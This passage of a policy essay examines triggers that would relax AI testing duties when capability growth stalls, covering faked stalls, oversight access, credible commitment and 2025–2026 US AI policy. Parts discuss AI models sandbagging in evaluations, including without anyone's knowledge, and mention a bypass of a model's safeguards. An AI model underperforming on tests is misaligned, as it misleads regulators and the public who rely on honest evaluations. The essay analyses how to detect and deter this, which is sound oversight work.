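A government could also hide a programme from its own regulator. The US keeps its official benchmarks of cyber skill classified, so a civilian evaluator might declare a plateau when intelligence officials knew that capabilities were still growing. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving a few evaluators security clearance and letting them veto a plateau finding without publishing the reason.

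### People who want the rule to stay

Others would gain from making progress look faster than it is. Licensed auditors would lose work if testing duties got lighter, and a regulator might lose staff. Campaigners may sincerely believe that a stall is temporary and present the evidence to support that view. A large company might prefer to keep rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

People who want the rules to stay strict could exaggerate progress by switching to a benchmark on which scores are rising quickly, or by giving new models far more computing power in tests than the old ones had. Choosing the benchmarks in advance would prevent the first trick, and testing every model under the same conditions would prevent the second.

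It is easier to fake a stall than to fake progress, because a model can fail a test it is able to pass but can't solve a new problem that is too hard for it. The main exception is a model that saw the answers during training, which testers can guard against by keeping their questions private. Test scores are therefore more likely to understate a model's capability than to overstate it, and scores that are too low could loosen the rules by mistake.

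An AI company that wants lighter duties has a reason to persuade regulators that its models have stalled, but its investors want to hear that the models are improving. Regulators should compare what the company tells them with what it tells investors. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for misleading investors, so its statements to them may be a useful check on its official scores.

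### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently in an official test. Starting with the 2009 models, software in the cars sold in the United States detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

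A team at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, exposed this by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, when US regulators were threatening not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

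An AI regulator could make the same comparison by checking whether a model does better in everyday work than in official tests. This is easiest with released models, because nobody outside an AI company can try an internal model without permission, whereas anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it. The case also shows the limits of punishment. Volkswagen's €30 billion loss was larger than any gain from cheating would have been, but the risk of such a loss didn't deter the company, presumably because the people involved expected to get away with it.

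### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so banks have a reason to choose models that understate risk. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans and found that banks systematically understated risk. Loans that banks assessed with their own models had lower reported risk but higher default rates. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

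In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets are now supposed to be at least

max(M, 0.725 × A)

where M is the figure from the bank's own models and A is the figure from a standard method that regulators set. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. With a 10% capital requirement, it needs £7.25 billion of capital instead of £6 billion. Regulators don't have to prove that the bank's models are wrong or that anyone acted in bad faith. Countries have been slow to adopt the floor, and many are still phasing it in.

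Setting a floor on measured growth at, say, half the growth predicted from companies' compute use would defeat the purpose of the trigger. If companies kept spending more on compute during a real plateau, the floor would make growth appear to continue.

A minimum set of duties that always applied would work better. For example, a law could require evaluators to test at least a quarter of releases, chosen at random, even when the index looked flat. A developer that faked a stall could then avoid at most three-quarters of its testing. If it released eight models over two years, evaluators would have a 90% chance of testing at least one of them (1 − 0.75^8).

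### What regulators could check

To count unreleased models, a regulator must know they exist. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that current laws give regulators little help with this. California and New York cover internal use, but their laws call for summaries of the risks rather than the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to verify the summaries independently. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to ask. By contrast, US nuclear regulators have inspectors on site at power plants.

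METR's work with Anthropic in 2025 gives some idea of what access can achieve. METR asked the company to complete a checklist, which asked, among other things, whether it had trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant ability and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform. On another item, Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. However, METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of training compute.

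METR (2026) later reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the company cited a survey on model use that gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and other problems. These reviews caught mistakes and weak arguments by a cooperating company, but reviewers would need legal powers to inspect records and choose whom to interview to catch a company that wanted to deceive them.

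The AI Futures Project proposes auditors who work inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees, to check how the companies use their compute. For a plateau trigger, each developer could list every large training run and the model it produced. Auditors would compare the list with chip logs, electricity bills and accounts, then test any model that seemed to be missing from it. Such records work well for finding a secret frontier model, but they can't show that a known model scored below its real ability. They also become less useful as algorithms improve, because a developer needs fewer chips to reach the same capability and can hide the run more easily.

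Whistleblowers are most useful against schemes that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is about 87%. If only five members of a testing team know about a weak set-up, the chance is about 18%. California protects some employees who report problems, but New York's law doesn't, according to Kwon and Casper. Whistleblowers also can't report a model that is sandbagging without anyone's knowledge.

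Penalties would have to be large because the chance of discovery may be small. If cheating saved a company $40 million and the chance of discovery were 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Regulators shouldn't fine companies for low scores alone, since the AISI exercise suggests they would often punish the wrong companies. They could instead fine companies for false records and undisclosed models, which are easier to prove.

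Withdrawing the relaxation is a better response to a score that proves too low. If a later test showed that a model was much more capable than its official result indicated, full duties could return at once, without any finding of blame. This would remove most of the gain from cheating, though the company would keep what it had saved until then.

### One company or the whole frontier

A law could judge each developer separately, so that one whose models had stopped improving got lighter duties even while its rivals advanced. That would be easy to game, because each developer could fake its own stall and keep the whole benefit. Requiring every developer to show a stall would make the law much harder to game. Suppose each of five developers would cheat with 30% probability, independently. If the law judged them separately, there would be an 83% chance that at least one got lighter duties by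 cheating. If all five had to show a stall, the chance that all of them cheated would be about 0.2%.

The second figure is too optimistic, since developers near the frontier matter most and may have the same reasons to hide progress. But competition would make a false stall hard to maintain. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. If every closed developer hid its progress and open models kept improving by 14 points a year, the open models would pass the highest public score in about seven months.

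Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because open developers learn from the closed models that companies release. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Even with that delay, open models would need to raise the record by only 4 points in the second year to stop a two-year trigger from firing.

The trigger should also follow the best score rather than an average or a total. If five developers each gained 14 points a year and three of them hid their gains, average growth would appear to fall to 5.6 points, but the best score would still rise by 14. Mehta's surge index adds up figures from the most important companies, so each company that hid some of its figures would lower the index.

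Under an industry-wide trigger, an honest company whose own models have stalled would still have to meet its full duties as long as a rival was advancing. This seems fair for rules that exist because frontier models are improving. Companies that lag far behind could get relief through an adaptive licence, which depends on evidence about their own models.

Requiring all developers to show a stall does not fix weak tests, since the same small budget could flatten everyone's scores at once. Models from different companies might also sandbag in similar ways if their training was similar. The third premise is therefore fairly safe against a company that withholds its best model, but it depends on official testers having enough money and access to draw out every model's best performance. Lawmakers could help ensure this by writing a minimum testing budget into the law and stopping the two-year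 clock whenever spending fell below it.

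## Whether a promise to loosen can be believed and can last

Even if regulators can recognise a stall and developers can't fake one, a downward trigger still depends on future officials doing what lawmakers promised, perhaps many years earlier. The argument's fourth premise is that people can rely on the law to loosen when growth stalls, and the fifth is that they can rely on it to tighten again when growth resumes.

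### Plans that look worse when they fall due

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan for a government to announce is often one that it won't want to carry out. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

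The problem in this example arises because the government's incentives change once people have acted, not because anyone is dishonest. To avoid it, the government needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others expect it to keep because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt the government.

A promise to loosen AI rules is hard to rely on because lawmakers make it to get something now, such as a company's support for a bill or early access to its unreleased models. By the time growth stalls, they already have what they wanted. An official who then loosens the rules gains little, but will probably take the blame if a model later helps someone attack a power grid.

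A company that expects this will offer less in return. Suppose cooperating costs it c, lighter duties would be worth b, and q is the chance that growth stalls and officials then keep their promise. The company cooperates only if

qb > c

Suppose lighter duties would save a company $20 million a year for three years, or $60 million in total. If cooperating costs $24 million, it is worthwhile only if the company sees more than a 40% chance of getting that saving. A company that thought a stall was less likely than that wouldn't be persuaded, even if it trusted the government completely.

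The promise to tighten again is for the public, and it comes due at an awkward time. When growth resumes, new models are especially valuable and companies are eager to sell them, so a government will be tempted to wait. A legislator who worries about safety should accept lighter rules only if

B > s(1 − r)L

where B is the benefit of lighter rules during the stall, s is the chance that growth resumes, r is the chance that the rules then return, and L is the loss if they don't. If L is nine times B and growth has a 50% chance of resuming, r must be above 78%.

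Lawmakers need both the public and those bound by the rules to believe them, but some designs reassure one group while making the other less sure. For example, AI chips whose rules could only loosen would make their owners nearly certain that the rules wouldn't tighten, but would give the public no assurance.

### What can hold a later legislature to a promise

As Kysar explains, one Congress can't bind the next. A later majority could repeal a trigger for loosening the rules the day before it was due to fire, if the president agreed.

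Congress has often overridden its own automatic rules. The Gramm–Rudman law of 1985 required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded a cap, and later Congresses raised or suspended the caps several times. A formula also limited what Medicare paid doctors, but Congress overrode it more often than not and abolished it in 2015. By contrast, Congress has kept the inflation adjustment of tax brackets since 1981.

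The two probably differ because the Medicare formula imposed sudden losses on an organised profession, while the tax adjustment spares almost everyone a tax increase. A downward trigger is more like the tax adjustment, because it relieves the companies that would otherwise lobby against the rule. A re-tightening clause is more like the Medicare formula, because it would suddenly burden a few rich companies that would know roughly when to start lobbying. The fifth premise is therefore harder to satisfy than the fourth.

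Lawmakers can still make a promise harder to break. The most useful method is to make keeping it the default, so that breaking it requires a new law. Defaults also affect how people describe a change. Kysar notes that because Social Security benefits rise automatically, people call a slower rise a cut. Similarly, if an AI law already scheduled the return of full testing, a legislator who wanted to stop that return would have to defend a cut in safety testing.

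An independent body can also help, because officials with fixed terms lose less from an unpopular decision than elected politicians do and have a professional reputation to protect. Published indicators make a broken promise easier to see, since anyone can check whether the condition has been met. But governments can pressure the people who produce the numbers. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. An AI index would be safer if several organisations calculated it, including some outside the government.

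None of this helps much if both Congress and the president dislike the result. Kysar uses a simple model to predict when they would step in. To apply it here, suppose majorities in both chambers want evaluators to test 60% of new AI models, and the president wants 30%. Any rule between those figures is stable, because a change in either direction would be worse for one side, which would block it. A rule that required them to test every model wouldn't be stable, since both sides would prefer 60%.

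Suppose a downward trigger has cut testing from 100% to 50% during a stall, which puts it in the stable range. When growth resumes, the re-tightening clause restores 100% testing, and Congress and the president then have good reason to agree on a bill that lowers it to 60%. Full testing would last only if the renewed growth also changed their minds, or if Congress was too busy or divided to act.

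### Do rules that relax survive longer?

Mehta argues that a framework that visibly relaxes during plateaus is more likely to survive changes of government than one that only tightens. If this is right, a trigger for loosening the rules would help preserve the strict rules as well as protect the companies.

The idea is plausible, because opponents of a rule often complain that it will never ease, and that complaint would be harder to make after the rule had eased once. The history of ALARA, the radiation standard with no clear stopping point, fits the argument. But Mehta makes the claim in passing and doesn't test it, and some other evidence in the same paper weighs against it. In 2023, US regulators tightened their process for deciding which financial firms are important enough to need extra supervision, and in 2026 they proposed reversing part of the change. Mehta cites this as a sign that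 even mature systems follow political cycles.

A rule also can't win support by relaxing until a stall has happened. If stalls as serious as the AI winters begin in about 3% of years, and a regulator needs two years to confirm one, a stall must begin in the first two years of a four-year presidential term for the rule to relax before the term ends. The chance of that is about 6% (1 − 0.97²). Most new governments would inherit a rule that had never relaxed, and would have to trust that its trigger worked.

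At that rate, the median wait for a stall is about 23 years. If each new presidential term brought a 10% chance of repeal, a trigger would have a 59% chance of surviving five terms (0.9^5). If the trigger existed only in an executive order and each term brought a 50% chance of revocation, it would have about a 3% chance. Two AI winters are too few for a reliable forecast, and a stall could come much sooner. But a promise that may go unused for decades needs a stronger legal basis than one due next year.

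Mehta accepts that a framework resting on a single executive instrument is fragile, and hopes that a voluntary pilot would leave behind a detailed design for later legislation. Mehta also wants sunset clauses, so that a hostile government couldn't inherit the reporting system and use it for surveillance or to punish companies it disliked. These clauses are a reasonable precaution, but they would also give opponents regular chances to let the system lapse.

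### An experiment with built-in exits

A downward trigger might also help a law pass. In the closest evidence, *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested whether an exit clause makes people more willing to support a law.

In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through an online work platform. Each person read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid (here, the public health insurance for people with low incomes). The law could be liberal, conservative or neutral. For instance, the liberal law on overdoses would have legalised places where people can take drugs with medical help nearby, and the conservative one would have increased the penalties for possession. Underhill and Ayres also randomly assigned one of three endings:

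- The law had no end date.
- The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.
- The law would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Neither kind of sunset raised support overall, though both raised it for conservative laws but not for liberal or neutral ones. The effect came largely from liberals, who became more willing to accept conservative laws that had a sunset, while conservatives didn't become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromised.

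The difference between liberals and conservatives is less certain than the overall result. Underhill and Ayres hadn't predicted it, they ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, and their sample had only 556 conservatives and 857 liberals. Both parts of the experiment also concerned health goals that liberals tended to rate as more important than conservatives did.

A smaller result may be the most interesting one for downward triggers. Both kinds of sunset made people think Congress was less likely to keep a law that had failed. Participants therefore partly believed the exit clause, but this didn't raise their overall support. Making a promise believable may not win much support if people mainly object to the law itself.

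The experiment provides little evidence about how AI companies or legislators would react. The participants had no money at stake, and most had probably never negotiated over a bill. The conditional sunset also depended on whether the law had succeeded and would have ended the whole law, while a downward trigger depends on the technology and ends only some duties. No version included a promise to bring the law back.

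Evidence from Congress is more favourable. Underhill and Ayres describe a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from 2007 to 2009. About 13% of the bills with time limits passed, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%. Other differences between the bills could still explain some of the gap, but legislators may value a second chance to fight a law more than the public does.

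Disagreement about the future could also make a trigger easier to negotiate. Underhill and Ayres suggest that legislators may accept a conditional sunset if each side is confident that the evidence will support its view. A legislator who expects AI to plateau soon should value a downward trigger highly, and one who expects rapid growth should expect to give up little by agreeing to it. This would be worth testing by showing legislative staff the same AI bill with no trigger, with a downward trigger, and with a downward trigger plus a re-tightening clause.

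### American AI rules since 2025

Recent American policy shows how AI rules can change when they aren't tied to a measurement. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. One president can cancel another's executive order with a signature, so companies and the public had little reason to expect Biden's order to last.

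In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a set of export controls. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. It didn't cite a slowdown in AI progress as a reason.

Thirteen months later, the government abruptly tightened its controls. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

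In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could find without a bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

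The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a safeguard failure is. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

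No measured stall or surge set off any of these changes. Epoch AI's index rose at about its usual pace throughout the period, and Fable 5 was just as capable when the government restricted it as when access returned. Capabilities were also growing quickly when the EU delayed its high-risk duties and when Anthropic decided to drop its commitment to pause.

None of these events involved a downward trigger, so they don't test how one would work. But they show that a trigger controlled by a president or minister would be hard to trust. The main difficulty is that nobody outside the government could have predicted when it would act or what would satisfy it. Speed is less of an obstacle to re-tightening, since the June order shows that an executive can tighten rules within hours when it wants to.

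Loosening can also remove the legal tools needed to tighten rules later. According to the Harvard Law Review, the diffusion rule would have created an export-control category for model weights. By the time the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models, it had rescinded the rule, so it had to rely on a private letter to one company. A re-tightening clause should therefore preserve the legal definitions, reporting channels and enforcement powers while the duties are lighter.

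The government has since written a framework for frontier models but hasn't published it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished it in early August and calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. A secret framework can't be a credible commitment, because the public can't tell when officials depart from it.

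### Interests on both sides

People come to depend on the absence of a rule just as they do on a rule. If testing duties eased for three years, companies would get used to quicker releases, their customers would build products around frequent upgrades, and investors would value the companies accordingly. When capability growth resumed, all of these people would stand to lose from full testing. They would also be easy to organise. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people within days of its release, and a company facing stricter rules could ask users like these to complain to their representatives.

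Companies would also have a persuasive argument about foreign competition. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the belief is mistaken, partly because leads in AI are short-lived, and that it persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

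Abiri uses the narrow gap as an argument against deregulation, but politically the gap could favor it. After a long plateau, the leading countries would probably be almost level. The first to restore full testing would seem to risk losing the race just as it restarted. A re-tightening clause would be easier to keep if several countries had similar clauses tied to the same index, so that they all tightened at about the same time.

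Auditors and compliance staff would resist loosening. If ten developers each paid outside testers $4 million a year and a downward trigger cut that spending to a quarter, the testers would lose $30 million a year in revenue. They might question the index or ask for another year of data, and some of their objections could be right.

Large AI companies might quietly side with the testers, because strict rules hurt smaller rivals more. If full duties cost $20 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion but 40% for one that earns $50 million. The large company has also hired its compliance staff already.

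Resistance to tightening would probably be stronger than resistance to loosening, since AI developers have far more money than auditors, and users notice a delayed product more than an unnecessary test. Lawmakers could prepare for this while the rules are light, for example by requiring a company that saves $20 million a year on testing to put $5 million of it into a reserve each year. After three years, the reserve would cover the extra cost of full testing for nine months. The company couldn't argue that it had no money for testers, and officials wouldn't need Congress to approve a new budget.

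### Who should control the trigger

Lawmakers could leave the decision to a formula, an independent body or themselves:

| Who decides | Will the rules loosen? | Will they tighten again? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula in a statute | Probably, if the index is sound | Probably, unless lawmakers override it | It can't recognise a misleading measurement |
| An independent body | Probably, if it has a deadline | It depends on who appoints and funds it | Political pressure and capture by industry |
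| The legislature | Only if companies lobby hard | Probably too late | Votes turn on unrelated disputes |

Kysar prefers a formula to an agency mainly because a formula doesn't depend on the wishes of the current president. But a formula would loosen the rules just as reliably if the benchmarks had saturated or testers had missed what a model could do.

An independent body could catch such mistakes, but it might also abuse its power. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety regulator to retaliate against companies that have fallen out of favour, and suggests letting courts review major decisions. This worry is realistic. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic in June, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk a few months earlier.

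Legislatures have the best democratic claim to decide, but they are slow. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, explain why legislatures shouldn't simply hand the decision to an agency. When Congress gives an agency broad powers, the agency may use them decades later for something the original legislators never imagined and the current ones wouldn't approve. The June order may be an example, since its legal basis was probably a 2018 law on exports. Adler and Walker want Congress to reauthorise such powers regularly, but the record of sunset clauses suggests that an AI trigger would then be at serious risk of lapsing by accident.

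A better way to limit the independent body's power would be for the statute to list two or three levels of testing and let the body choose only among them, based on evidence about capability growth. The body couldn't invent new restrictions, punish a single company or abolish testing.

Tightening should still be automatic, though the body could cancel it afterwards if the jump in the index turned out to be an error. Loosening should require a decision by the body. To keep the promise to companies, the law should give the body 90 days to publish a decision with reasons once the index has been flat for two years. If it missed the deadline, a company could ask a court to order a decision, so officials couldn't delay indefinitely. The rules would stay strict in the meantime.

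The protection a statute gives depends on the country. In the United States, repeal usually needs both chambers and the president, and often 60 votes in the Senate. In Britain, a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually change a law within a year. Companies and the public there would have less reason to trust the statute's wording, and more would depend on the independence of the body that applies it. In the EU, a change to the AI Act needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and national governments. That makes a trigger hard to repeal, and also hard to fix if it is badly designed.
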